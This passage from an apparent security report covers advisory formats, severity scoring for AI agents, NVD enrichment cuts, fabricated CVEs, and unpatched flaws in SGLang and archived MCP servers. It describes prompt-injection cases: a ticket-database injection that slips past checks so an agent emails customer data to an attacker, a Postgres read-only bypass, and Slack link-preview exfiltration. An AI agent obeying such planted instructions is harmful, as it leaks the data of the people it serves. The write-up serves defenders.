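The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard file format for whole advisories, maintained by the standards body OASIS. A CSAF file begins with information about the advisory, including its revision history. A product tree then lists products and versions, and can record that one product is a component of another. The last part gives the status, severity and available remedies for each vulnerability. In this format, Red Hat can state that vLLM is part of AI Inference Server 3.2, mark that combination as affected and link it to the fixed build. A vendor can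 also distinguish a workaround from a fix, or state that it plans no fix, so customers don't have to guess what an empty field means.

The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) covers only whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. The supplier marks the product as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". It should justify "not affected", for example by stating that the vulnerable code is absent or never runs. Suppliers can publish VEX statements as CSAF files or in several other formats.

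Suppose a vendor includes vLLM in its product but removes the part that accepts images. A scanner that finds vLLM 0.13 inside would still raise an alert for CVE-2026-22778. With a VEX statement from the vendor, the scanner could drop the alert and show the reason. Red Hat's entries in the CVE record also mark some products as "unaffected", but they don't give a reason that a customer could check.

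VEX is harder to use for agents, because their exposure can depend on settings that the customer changes. A vendor might correctly declare its assistant "not affected" by an attack that sends data out by email, because the email tool is off by default, but the statement would be false for a customer who turned the tool on. The vendor would have to name the configuration the statement covers, and the customer's scanner would have to be able to read that configuration.

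All these formats need an unambiguous way to name software. The NVD uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). Red Hat's entry for AI Inference Server 3.2 includes the name cpe:/a:redhat:ai_inference_server:3.2::el9, in which "a" stands for application, the next parts are the vendor, product and version, and the last part refers to Enterprise Linux 9. Somebody has to choose the vendor and product names, and everyone else has to use the same ones.

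A package URL (PURL) instead identifies software by where it comes from. For example, pkg:pypi/vllm@0.14.0 means version 0.14.0 of the vllm package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. A program can usually work out the PURL from the installed package, without waiting for anybody to choose a name. PURLs can also identify models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, down to an exact revision of the files, but this won't help if somebody has copied the weights elsewhere under a new name.

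At the CVE Program's forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers as a major obstacle to matching a vulnerability in a component to the products that contain it. Poor matching produces false alarms that people have to check by hand. Olandt recommended storing the PURLs of original components in a product's list of parts and searching for those directly. This would suit AI products well because so many contain the same few serving programs.

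### Severity scores for AI agents

A CVSS base score combines how an attacker reaches a vulnerability, how difficult the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account or another person's help, and how much the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. These criteria work well for software that serves AI models. In *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, the bug bounty company Intigriti also considers CVSS suitable for many AI security findings, though not for safety problems such as harmful advice.

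An agent is harder to score. CVSS doesn't include a measured success rate, so an attack that works every time can receive the same score as one that works once in a hundred attempts. The damage also depends heavily on what the agent can do. The same hidden instruction might produce a misleading summary in one company and a fraudulent payment in another. CVSS lets each organisation adjust a score to its own circumstances, but the score in a public database can't reflect which tools a particular customer has connected.

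OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has proposed an additional score for agents called AIVSS. The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and then rates ten characteristics of the agent:

- whether it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- whether ordinary language directs its actions
- how much information about its surroundings it uses
- how much its behaviour varies for the same input
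- how difficult its decisions are to trace
- whether it keeps a memory between sessions
- whether it can take on different identities or permissions
- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can change its own instructions, tools or code

Each characteristic gets 0, 0.5 or 1. If *B* is the CVSS base score and *F* is the sum of the ten ratings, the formula is:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

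*T* depends on how far attackers have got. It is 1 if the vulnerability is under active attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones, and 0.67 with strong ones. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place.

Suppose a vulnerability in the insurer's assistant has a base score of 6.0, which counts as medium. Ordinary language directs the assistant's actions, so it scores 1 for that characteristic. It scores 0.5 for each of six others, which are present in a limited form, and 0 for the last three, so *F* is 4. With a working demonstration and no mitigations, these characteristics add 4 × 0.4 × 0.97, or about 1.55. The final score is 7.6, which counts as high. Partial mitigations would lower it to 6.3.

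This method is useful because it makes the assessor consider the agent as well as the software bug. OWASP gives the example of a vulnerability that might score 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS, and concludes that restricting the agent would help more than patching the bug. That makes sense for prompt injection, where a patch rarely removes the weakness, but it is less convincing when a patch removes the bug completely, because the agent would then have nothing left to amplify.

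The formula also contradicts OWASP's description of the CVSS score as a floor, because *M* multiplies the whole result, including the CVSS part. Strong mitigations set *M* to 0.67, so even a vulnerability with the maximum score of 10 comes out at 6.7, or medium. An organisation that overestimates its defences could therefore rank a critical vulnerability far too low. OWASP treats 0.67 as provisional and expects to revise it using data from real deployments.

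AIVSS also has no input for the measured success rate. The assessor records how variable the agent's behaviour is, and more variability raises the score, but an attack that works 1% of the time and one that works 80% of the time could get the same rating. The ten characteristics have equal weight, so full memory between sessions counts for as much as full access to powerful tools. Because the ratings are so rough, it is sensible to follow OWASP's advice to compare severity bands, and not to average scores or make much of small differences between them.

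The OWASP AIVSS project announced v0.8 of its scoring system on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and no later version seems to have appeared by early December. The project is also working on a decision tree that would give organisations an action to take instead of a score. For now, an organisation that deploys agents could use AIVSS to compare vulnerabilities in them, but is unlikely to find AIVSS scores in advisories.

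Jailbreaks may get a separate scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has proposed one based on what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use.

### What reaches a scanner after NIST's change

Enrichment adds CPE names to a CVE record, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, and many scanners rely on those names. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every CVE record.

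The number of CVEs submitted each year to NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its staff couldn't keep up. They enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still had a backlog that had been building since early 2024. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

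*NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists three groups of vulnerabilities that NIST has given priority to since 15 April 2026. The first group is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which records vulnerabilities that attackers have used. SecurityWeek reported that NIST aims to enrich these within a day. The second group affects software that the US federal government uses, and the third affects "critical software" as defined under a 2021 executive order, such as operating systems and programs that manage users' identities.

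Other new records still appear in the NVD, but with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST also gave this status to all backlogged records that the NVD published before 1 March 2026. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and staff will consider the request as resources allow.

AI software has no category of its own among these priorities. A widely used program such as vLLM might qualify because federal agencies use it, though outsiders can't easily check which software those agencies use. An MCP server written by a single developer probably won't qualify unless attackers are already exploiting it. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities.

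The effect on a scanner depends on who wrote the record. For CVE-2026-22778, GitHub supplied an exact version range and Red Hat added its own products, so a scanner could use their data without the NVD. But the record for a flaw in the insurer's small MCP server may have no severity score or weakness type if MITRE had to assign the ID as a last resort, and the NVD may no longer add them.

A record might describe the affected versions only in a sentence such as "the claims connector before 1.4 exposes stored passwords". An engineer who knew that the insurer had version 1.3 would understand it immediately. But without affected-product data, a scanner can't connect the record to the program on the insurer's server, and its results look the same as if the server had no known vulnerability. A scanner that searched descriptions for similar names would raise many false alarms.

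A serious vulnerability without a score can be overlooked, because many organisations sort vulnerabilities by severity or only look at those above a certain score. NIST has stopped routinely adding its own score when the CNA has already provided one. This avoids duplicate work, but customers will less often have a second opinion on a score that a vendor gave its own product.

The NVD may also not keep up with later changes. Its staff used to re-analyse every enriched record that changed, but now do so only if they know the change materially affects their data. The record for CVE-2026-22778 carries a notice that it has changed since enrichment and the NVD's data may need amending. A scanner that reads only the NVD's product names could therefore miss what Red Hat added in June.

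A deploying organisation therefore shouldn't rely on the NVD alone. It can use a scanner that also reads CNA data, OSV and suppliers' advisories, and subscribe to advisories for the few AI components that matter most to it. The scanner also needs an accurate inventory of what is installed.

### Records of vulnerabilities that don't exist

A record can contain all the data a scanner needs and still be false. In July 2026 somebody used a new GitHub account to publish dozens of advisories, many of them for SQLite, a small database program built into a huge number of products. The reported vulnerabilities had CVE IDs, and several had critical severity scores. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) found that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were fabricated. The remaining one described a real bug, but with unverified details.

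Researchers at JFrog, the software security company where Berger is a researcher, examined six of the SQLite records. They compared each advisory with the source code of the version it named, built that version on an isolated system, and ran the supplied attack with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. One advisory attributed the vulnerability to a function that SQLite's developers had added about two years after the named version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that was only 2,706 lines long. A third described a fix in version 3.51.3, but the file that supposedly contained it hadn't changed since the previous release.

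This is strong evidence for those six. Berger describes the audit of the other advisories only briefly, so the total of 54 has less published detail to support it. The conclusion that AI wrote the advisories relies partly on a text-detection program, and such programs make mistakes, although invented functions and line numbers are typical AI errors.

Berger reports that the NVD quickly rated some of the false records critical, as did CISA's enrichment. Half of the six records that JFrog examined had a CPE name pointing to SQLite 3.41.0, so a scanner could have flagged real installations. Red Hat first gave one of them the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6. The insurer could easily have received one of these alerts, because Python normally includes SQLite and most serving software uses Python. Berger also warns that an AI agent that automatically repairs vulnerabilities might change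 working code to fix a bug that isn't there.

Berger blames the lack of checks. Anyone can submit a description through MITRE's public form without proving who they are, and nobody in the process has to reproduce the bug before the record spreads to other databases. But stricter rules would also hurt finders who can't get an answer from a maintainer, because they rely on being able to request an ID from MITRE without the maintainer's agreement.

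On the day JFrog published its analysis, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) noted that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch. If the rejections included the one real bug, it would have lost its ID too. Rejected records stay on the CVE list so that people can see they are invalid. An organisation that had already opened an urgent ticket would have to notice the change and close it.

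Some of the warning signs take only minutes to check. The SQLite project keeps its own list of genuine vulnerabilities, and none of these records were on it. The records also didn't link to any code change that fixed the problem. A missing entry on the maintainer's list is a much weaker warning sign for a small AI tool, whose maintainer may not publish advisories at all.

### Whether more CVEs mean more danger

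JFrog published its findings on 30 July 2026, the same day as the CVE Program's forum on vulnerability discovery with AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries had registered for the forum. Several participants said they were seeing fewer obviously bad reports and more that were well written but still wrong. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, especially when someone asks a model directly for a CVSS score. Models may do better when they assess each component of the score against its definition.

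Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a tool that checks whether the files and functions in a report exist before a maintainer reads it. This check would probably have caught several of the false SQLite advisories. It wouldn't catch a report that cites real code but describes it incorrectly.

Other speakers objected to calling the growth in CVEs a catastrophe. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out that the catalogue exists to give vulnerabilities names. More organisations now assign IDs, so some of the growth comes from problems that would previously have gone unrecorded. A vulnerability was just as dangerous before it had a number, and publishing it gives operators a chance to respond. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence added that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number that attackers use. Truesec, a security company,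 likewise found no rise in known exploited vulnerabilities to match the rise in reports.

This is a good reason not to treat the number of CVEs as a measure of danger. But the count of known exploited vulnerabilities also has limits, because somebody has to detect an attack and identify the vulnerability used. That may be less likely for a new AI tool that few security products monitor. Growth in CVEs also creates work even if most of the new vulnerabilities are harmless, because someone has to find the few that matter. Truesec warned that CVE records and CVSS scores may have become less reliable for deciding what to patch first.

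Chris Nims of Capital One, a US bank, suggested spending less time on that decision, because engineers can take longer to debate whether a vulnerability is exploitable than to fix it. Capital One uses AI to write fixes, and about 80% of those Nims discussed needed no changes from reviewers. This approach suits an organisation that can update its software frequently and test it automatically. It would work for many of the libraries in the insurer's assistant, but not for the model itself, because each replacement must be tested again on real claims.

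## When maintainers do not answer

Most users of open-source software have to wait for the maintainers to release a corrected version, whereas a bank that writes its own fixes can install them as soon as they pass its tests. The maintainers may never reply to the person who reported the problem, as happened repeatedly in 2026 with SGLang, one of the serving programs the insurer could use to run its downloaded model.

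Between 12 March and 30 July, CERT/CC published five notes covering 14 vulnerabilities in SGLang. When each note came out, there was no patch, and the maintainers had not answered CERT/CC. The project was active, though. On 31 July, LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, published a development update with plans for the rest of the year.

| Note published | CVE IDs | Type of vulnerability | Earliest known report to the maintainers | Fix |
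|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | CVE-2026-3059, -3060, -3989 | Unsafe deserialisation | 4 February | Version 0.5.10 |
| 20 April | CVE-2026-5760 | Code hidden in a model file | Date not public | Version 0.5.11 |
| 18 May | CVE-2026-7301, -7302, -7304 | Unsafe deserialisation (two); writing files to the wrong place (one) | 10 March | None at publication |
| 16 July | CVE-2026-14890 | Unsafe deserialisation | Date not public | None at publication |
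| 30 July | CVE-2026-15969, -15971, -15974, -15976, -15977, -15978 | Running an attacker's code (three); reading internal files and services; leaking credentials; copying model weights | Date not public | None at publication |

Deserialisation means turning data from a file or message back into objects that a program can use. Pickle data can run code during this step.

### From the first report to the first fix

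Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, found the first two vulnerabilities. Orca says he reported them on 4 February, to SGLang's maintainers through GitHub and to CERT/CC. CERT/CC opened a case on 9 February, invited the maintainers to join it and set 26 March as the publication date. It wrote to the maintainers directly on 17 February and later planned to ask CISA for help. Nobody from SGLang replied.

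Christopher Cullen, who was coordinating the case at CERT/CC, then found the third vulnerability and wrote a patch himself. The patch made one affected component accept connections only from the machine it ran on by default, and moved its messages from pickle to msgpack where possible. Orca thought the first change would stop remote attacks but the second was only a partial fix, because the program could still fall back to pickle. CERT/CC sent the patch to the maintainers through GitHub on 3 March. They had not merged it when Orca published its findings on 11 March. CERT/CC published its note a day later, two weeks earlier than planned, and it isn't clear why.

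On 19 March an outside contributor, zwang86 (2026), cited CERT/CC's note in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* and proposed code to fix all three vulnerabilities. SGLang's maintainers began reviewing it within days. One of them, kpham-sgl, objected that attackers could get past the proposal's filter for pickle data, however strict its lists were. They agreed to use the filter only for the third vulnerability, in the crash-replay script, and to repair the two network components separately. The maintainers merged the smaller change on 27 March, 15 days after the note. On 7 April CERT/CC revised its note to state that version 0.5.10 addressed all three.

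Later that month, Cullen thanked everyone in the GitHub discussion and asked someone from SGLang to join CERT/CC's coordination platform, so that they could work on future problems before publication. Nobody appears to have answered him there.

### April to July

The vulnerability in the April note involved templates that model files can contain, which set out how to arrange text before the model receives it. SGLang let code in these templates run, so whoever made a model file could take over a server that used it to rank documents by relevance. vLLM's maintainers had fixed the same kind of weakness in late 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026).

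CERT/CC recommended processing the templates in a restricted environment. This requires changing SGLang's source code, so the advice was more useful to the maintainers than to most operators. The maintainers merged this change on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated entry in the company's vulnerability database. CERT/CC last revised its note two days before the merge, so anyone relying on the note alone will conclude there is still no patch.

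Researchers at Antiproof told SGLang's maintainers about the vulnerabilities described in the May note on 10 March, and CERT/CC notified SGLang on 2 April, 46 days before publishing the note. Two of the three vulnerabilities could let an attacker run code, and the third could let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. CERT/CC advised operators to keep SGLang's interfaces away from untrusted networks and restrict which machines could reach them. One vulnerability affects only an optional feature, but Antiproof found that SGLang's documentation recommends this feature for two well-known models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

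On 16 July CERT/CC again recorded no response from the maintainers, though it credited them with "strides" in dealing with unsafe deserialisation. It also suggested a new mitigation, a setting that turns off pickle for messages between SGLang's components.

The note of 30 July covered six more vulnerabilities, most of which an attacker could exploit without logging in. CERT/CC repeated its earlier advice and told operators to disable unused endpoints (addresses at which the server accepts requests). One of the six, CVE-2026-15969, let an attacker bypass the same pickle filter that kpham-sgl had called inadequate in March. At least one maintainer had therefore known about the general weakness for four months.

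Wiz's entry lists no fix for five of these six vulnerabilities, and it is unclear whether later versions fixed them. Even when someone contributes a fix, it can be left waiting for a maintainer to accept it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026), which covers a minor SGLang vulnerability published in June, notes that a proposed fix "awaits acceptance".

### The maintainers' side

SGLang's maintainers don't appear to have published a statement about the failed coordination, though they did comment on the March fix. One reviewer, ShangmingCai, thanked the contributor and called security important, but argued that operators typically run this kind of software on private or guarded networks, so the issues were "not as severe as depicted in the CVE".

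The two most serious March vulnerabilities affect only servers with certain features switched on, and Orca noted that a default server for text models isn't exposed to them. But Antiproof found that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide configures the program to accept connections on all of the machine's network interfaces. An operator who copies one of these examples needs a firewall or other protection to keep outsiders from connecting.

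The repair was also a lot of work. Orca counted more than 20 places where SGLang loads pickle data. zwang86 pointed out that some messages contain tensors (the arrays of numbers that models work with), which msgpack doesn't support. kpham-sgl preferred to check messages with a secret key, as NVIDIA does in TensorRT-LLM, but SGLang would then have to distribute the key and update every component that sends or receives messages. ShangmingCai asked for speed measurements before approving the filter, and these showed that it added less than a millionth of a second per message.

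The maintainers have moved to msgpack more widely, and their contributor guide now recommends msgpack or JSON over pickle. Both steps should reduce new vulnerabilities of this kind, but they don't give people who find them anyone to contact.

GitHub numbers issues and proposed code changes in one sequence, which gives a rough idea of how busy the project is. The March fix was number 20,904, and a roadmap that LMSYS linked to on 31 July was number 31,783, so there were almost 11,000 new items in 134 days, or about 80 a day. Most of them probably had nothing to do with security, and private vulnerability reports aren't part of this sequence. Still, a message from an unfamiliar organisation could easily get lost in a project this busy. Even zwang86, who was already discussing the fix with kpham-sgl, first messaged the wrong account when they tried to continue on Slack.

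AI-generated reports may add to maintainers' workload. Maintainers who have read several convincing but false reports have a good reason to put off opening the next one. This could explain why nobody at SGLang answered, but no maintainer gave it as a reason in the GitHub discussion. It is also a weaker explanation here than it would be for a stranger's report, since CERT/CC had validated the first vulnerabilities and later supplied a patch. The maintainers may also have lacked time. At least one seems to have had a company email address, so they may not all be volunteers, but a developer paid to make models run faster may have no more time for security reports than a volunteer.

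Other projects have made someone responsible for these reports. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes a team that assesses reports, works with finders and maintainers, and drafts advisories. SGLang doesn't appear to have an equivalent. Such a team can be small, as curl's is, though curl gets only a few reports a week.

### An advisory that lists no products

CERT/CC also publishes its notes as CSAF files, a machine-readable advisory format. It left the product list empty in the files for the April, May, 16 July and 30 July notes. According to a standard notice in the 30 July file, a CERT/CC note "primarily identifies vendors impacted by the advisory and not specific products".

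According to the notice, CERT/CC supports only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected". In the May note, SGLang's status was "Unknown", because its maintainers had made no statement. This may be why the file has no entry even for the vendor, although the text describes the vulnerabilities in detail.

Suppose the insurer runs SGLang 0.5.9. A **scanner** that reads the July file will find six CVE IDs and no product or version to compare with the insurer's software, so it can't raise an alert from this file. It can look up the IDs in other databases, but the data there may be wrong or late:

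- For CVE-2026-5760, CERT/CC's record first listed the affected version as "0.59", as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) shows. This was presumably a mistake for 0.5.9. The later version in MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) instead gives 8f3097e, which identifies a snapshot of the source code. A scanner that sees only "SGLang 0.5.9" in a package list can't match either.
- For CVE-2026-3059, GCVE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) reproduces a record that marks 0.5.10 as affected, although CERT/CC's own note gives 0.5.10 as the fix. A scanner using this record could flag a repaired server and miss the insurer's vulnerable one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) has a usable range, from 0.5.5 to 0.5.9.
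- For CVE-2026-7301, GitHub added a range from 0.5.5 to 0.5.12, which appears in GCVE's *GHSA-GWV6-PQ6M-P3RQ* (2026). The upper limit may only reflect the newest release at the time. If so, a scanner would wrongly treat later versions as safe.
- For CVE-2026-7302, the advisory for Python packages in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-538* (2026) appeared on 29 June, six weeks after CERT/CC's note.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) lists a score of 42 out of 100 for the records CERT/CC published over the previous 180 days. Some gaps are hard to avoid when CERT/CC writes a record without the supplier's help. But a finder can often supply the affected versions, as Antiproof did for all three of its vulnerabilities. The mistakes in version numbers were unrelated to the maintainers' silence.

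A security team can do more with the note than a scanner can, because people can read the text. The team can check whether the insurer uses SGLang, which of the affected features are on and who can reach the server, and then apply the mitigations. But it can't tell from the July note whether version 0.5.9 is affected or which later version would be safe. A prudent team would assume that every version is affected until there is evidence otherwise. It also has to keep checking SGLang's releases, because CERT/CC may not update its note when a fix arrives.

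An auditor can use the note to show that a public warning and some mitigations existed on 30 July, and then ask when the insurer saw the warning, who decided what to do, and whether the firewall rules and pickle setting match that decision. The auditor can't do the usual test of comparing the installed version with the fixed one, and a clean scan is poor evidence here.

### CERT/CC's 45-day timetable

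Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not there is a patch. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the vulnerability, or later if the fix requires a change to an established standard. It tells vendors about its publication plans, can negotiate another date, and includes vendors' statements even when they disagree with its assessment. It doesn't publish every report it receives.

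In its guidance for vendors, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them. That starting point fits the SGLang dates better. The original date for the March note was 45 days after CERT/CC opened the case and invited the maintainers, and the May note came 46 days after it notified the maintainers.

According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, if a vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn companies that build the vendor's product into their own, sends the vendor a reminder and then publishes the vulnerability. CERT/CC can also assign the CVE ID itself when no affected vendor is a CNA, so a finder who works with it doesn't have to go to a CNA of last resort.

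### Whether to publish without a patch

The main objection to publishing without a patch is that attackers read advisories too. CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* accepts that when the public learns of a vulnerability, adversaries do too, which makes the race between vendor and attacker more critical when no fix is ready. In 2020, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that only 3,164 of the 75,807 vulnerabilities in a six-year study, about 4%, had public exploits. For those that did, however, the median time to the exploit's publication was two days. AI tools have probably made exploits easier to write since then.

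Publishing without a fix is also unusual. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examined 312 CVEs related to Java software. A fix came before disclosure for 86% of them and after it for 6%, while 2% had no fix. AI serving software may well differ from Java software, but five consecutive notes without a patch is still a poor result.

The strongest reason to publish is that secrecy may not last. Antiproof independently found CVE-2026-3059, which Orca had already reported, and told the maintainers on 10 March, the day before Orca published. If two groups could find it within about five weeks, an attacker could have found it too. The ShadowMQ research had already drawn attention to this kind of mistake in AI serving software, so CERT/CC's notes probably gave attackers less new information than a note about an unfamiliar technique would have.

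CERT/CC also argues that finders often lose patience. Without a responsible way to make a vulnerability public, they may publish it themselves, sometimes with a working exploit, to pressure the vendor.

Publication also seems to have prompted fixes. The contributor who wrote the March fix cited CERT/CC's note, and the maintainers merged the April fix nine days after the note on that vulnerability. They might have made both changes anyway, but private contact had produced no visible result in the five weeks before the March note. As far as the public record shows, the later notes did less to prompt quick fixes.

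Some critics thought 45 days was too long. When CERT/CC introduced the policy in 2000, Allan Paller of the Systems Administration, Networking and Security Institute told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also recognised that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides. CERT/CC responds that 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation, and that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help.

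The case for publishing depends partly on what operators can do with the information. The May and July notes were useful to them because blocking network access prevents many of the attacks. The case for publishing the April note when it came out was weaker because its only recommendation was a code change, though operators who read it could still have avoided model files from unfamiliar sources.

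### Which events depend on the maintainer

*Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (Householder and Spring, 2022) presents a way to compare the outcomes of vulnerability disclosures. Its model tracks six events: the vendor becomes aware of the vulnerability, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public becomes aware, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks.

Three of these events have to happen in order, because a vendor can't prepare a fix for a vulnerability it doesn't know about, and nobody can deploy a fix that doesn't exist. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model* therefore describes four positions on the path to a fix: vendor unaware, vendor aware, fix ready and fix deployed. Each of the other three events either has or hasn't happened, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible states.

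The table applies the model to CVE-2026-5760, the April vulnerability.

| Event | Can it happen without the maintainers? | CVE-2026-5760 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | No | By 29 April at the latest |
| Fix ready | No, for an official fix | 29 April |
| Fix deployed | No, for an official fix | Differs for each operator |
| Public aware | Yes | 20 April |
| Exploit public | Yes | By 20 April |
| Attacks observed | Yes | None confirmed in Wiz's entry |

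When the maintainers didn't respond, progress toward a fix stopped, but other organizations could still publish and assess the vulnerability. CERT/CC published its CVE record at 13:46 UTC on 20 April. By 14:20, CISA had noted that a demonstration of the attack existed, according to the record in GCVE's database.

Householder and Spring also set out 12 preferences about the order of events. Four were not met for this vulnerability, because a fix was neither ready nor deployed before the public knew about it or before an exploit was public. CERT/CC considers deployment before public awareness impossible when operators have to install the fix themselves, because they first need to hear about it. Five other preferences concern attacks and could still go unmet if attackers used the vulnerability before operators had protected themselves. The remaining three depend on exactly when the maintainers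 learned of the problem and when the exploit appeared.

The model fits open-source software a little less well than commercial products. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* defines a fix as ready when the vendor has created and possesses it, so the patch that CERT/CC wrote in March didn't count as ready until the maintainers adopted it. But SGLang's code is public, so a capable operator could have made a similar change to its own copy. The operator would have had to test the change and reapply it after each update, which the insurer probably couldn't do for long.

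CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* defines a "forever day" as a vulnerability that people expect to remain unpatched indefinitely. This can happen when the vendor no longer exists. CERT/CC gives a reason to publish even then: exploits and attacks remain possible although no official fix can be expected. Operators can usually only isolate or retire the affected system. SGLang's maintainers, by contrast, were still working on the code and could fix a vulnerability at any time, as they did in versions 0.5.10 and 0.5.11.

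## When a project is archived or its maintainer calls the behaviour intended

Some maintainers answer a vulnerability report by saying they won't fix the problem, either because they no longer support the code or because they consider the behaviour intended. The people who run the software then have to repair it, replace it or keep attackers away from it themselves.

### Anthropic's archived SQLite server

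When Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024, it also published example MCP servers to show developers how to connect a model to common tools. These "reference" servers included ones for the database programs SQLite and Postgres and for the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic archived all three on 29 May 2025.

On 11 June 2025, the security company Trend Micro reported a vulnerability in the SQLite server. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* illustrates it with a company whose AI agent handles customer support tickets. The server inserts a customer's text directly into a database command, so an attacker can write a ticket that ends the entry early and adds a second one already marked "open". The company checks only pending tickets for prompt injection, so the second ticket skips the check. When someone later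 asks the agent to work through the open tickets, the agent reads the attacker's instructions and emails the customer file to the attacker.

Anthropic replied that the repository was an archived demonstration, so the report was "out of scope", and that it planned no patch. Trend Micro acknowledged that Anthropic had clearly advertised the code as a reference implementation that was not for production use.

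This defence is reasonable, because a company that publishes a teaching example hasn't promised to maintain it for every business that copies it. If it had to, it might publish fewer examples. A patch would also have done little for existing copies. By the time Anthropic archived the repository, people had forked or copied it more than 5,000 times, and the owner of each copy would have had to add the fix. That count probably overstates the danger, since many people fork a project without running it. The archived servers also share a repository, so some of those people may have wanted a different server.

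Trend Micro published a quick fix for owners of these copies. It lets the agent send the database command and the customer's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data. But if the model still writes the text into the command, the database can't tell them apart. The fix also rejects any command that contains a semicolon, which stops an attacker from adding a second command, but a single SQL command can add several tickets. A developer who applied the fix would need to test it against the original attack.

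### A Postgres repair that Anthropic didn't release

The Postgres server was supposed to give a model read-only access to a database. It opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's query and then cancelled the transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server accepted several commands at once, so an attacker's query could end the transaction and then delete every table. If the insurer's assistant used this server to look up claims, an instruction hidden in a claim document might get the model to send such a query.

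The insurer could limit the damage by giving the server a read-only database account, which Datadog recommends in any case. The attacker could still change the settings of a connection that other users share, for example by making the database cancel any query that takes longer than a millisecond.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the first version, which contains the vulnerability |
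| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports it through HackerOne |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of the first report, reports it again and supplies a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | The engineer sends the patch to Zed Industries, which maintains a fork; Zed releases a repaired version the same day |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes the code in its repository and archives the server |
| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic deprecates the server |
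| 21 August 2025 | Datadog publishes its findings |

Anthropic fixed the source code six months after the first report but never released a new version. The archived code contains the fix, but anyone who installed the server from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, would have received the vulnerable version 0.6.2. Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run software images, also kept the old version.

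The deprecation didn't stop people from installing the package. Six weeks later, in August 2025, the npm package still had about 21,000 downloads a week and the Docker image about 1,000. There may have been far fewer than 21,000 users, because automated systems often download the same package every time they build a program.

Anthropic's defence of the SQLite server is weaker here. Datadog had already written the patch and Anthropic had accepted it, so Anthropic only had to publish a release. That wouldn't have helped operators who had pinned their installation to version 0.6.2, but many others would have received the patch the next time they installed the server. Zed's version was also available, but operators had to know it existed and switch to a package with a different name.

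The Slack server could leak data through link previews. When an agent posts a link, Slack visits the address to prepare a preview. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent post a link to the attacker's website, with a password or private message in the address. Slack then sends that information to the website when it visits the link. This works even if the agent can post only to one private channel.

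The finder reported the problem on 27 May 2025, two days before Anthropic archived the server, though it is unclear whether the report influenced that decision. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a two-line change to turn off the previews. The finder wrote the advisory because Anthropic didn't plan to fix vulnerabilities in the archived servers, and the Slack server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week. Anthropic agreed to the advisory's publication but, as far as the finder could tell, did not intend to issue a CVE record.

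The CVE rules recommend assigning IDs even for products that no longer receive fixes, so lack of support wasn't a good reason to leave the Slack server's leak without a CVE record. The leak also resembles EchoLeak, which sent data out through an automatically loaded image and did receive an ID. Without an ID, a scanner that relies on CVE data can't warn anyone who still has the server.

### How MCP starts programs on a user's machine

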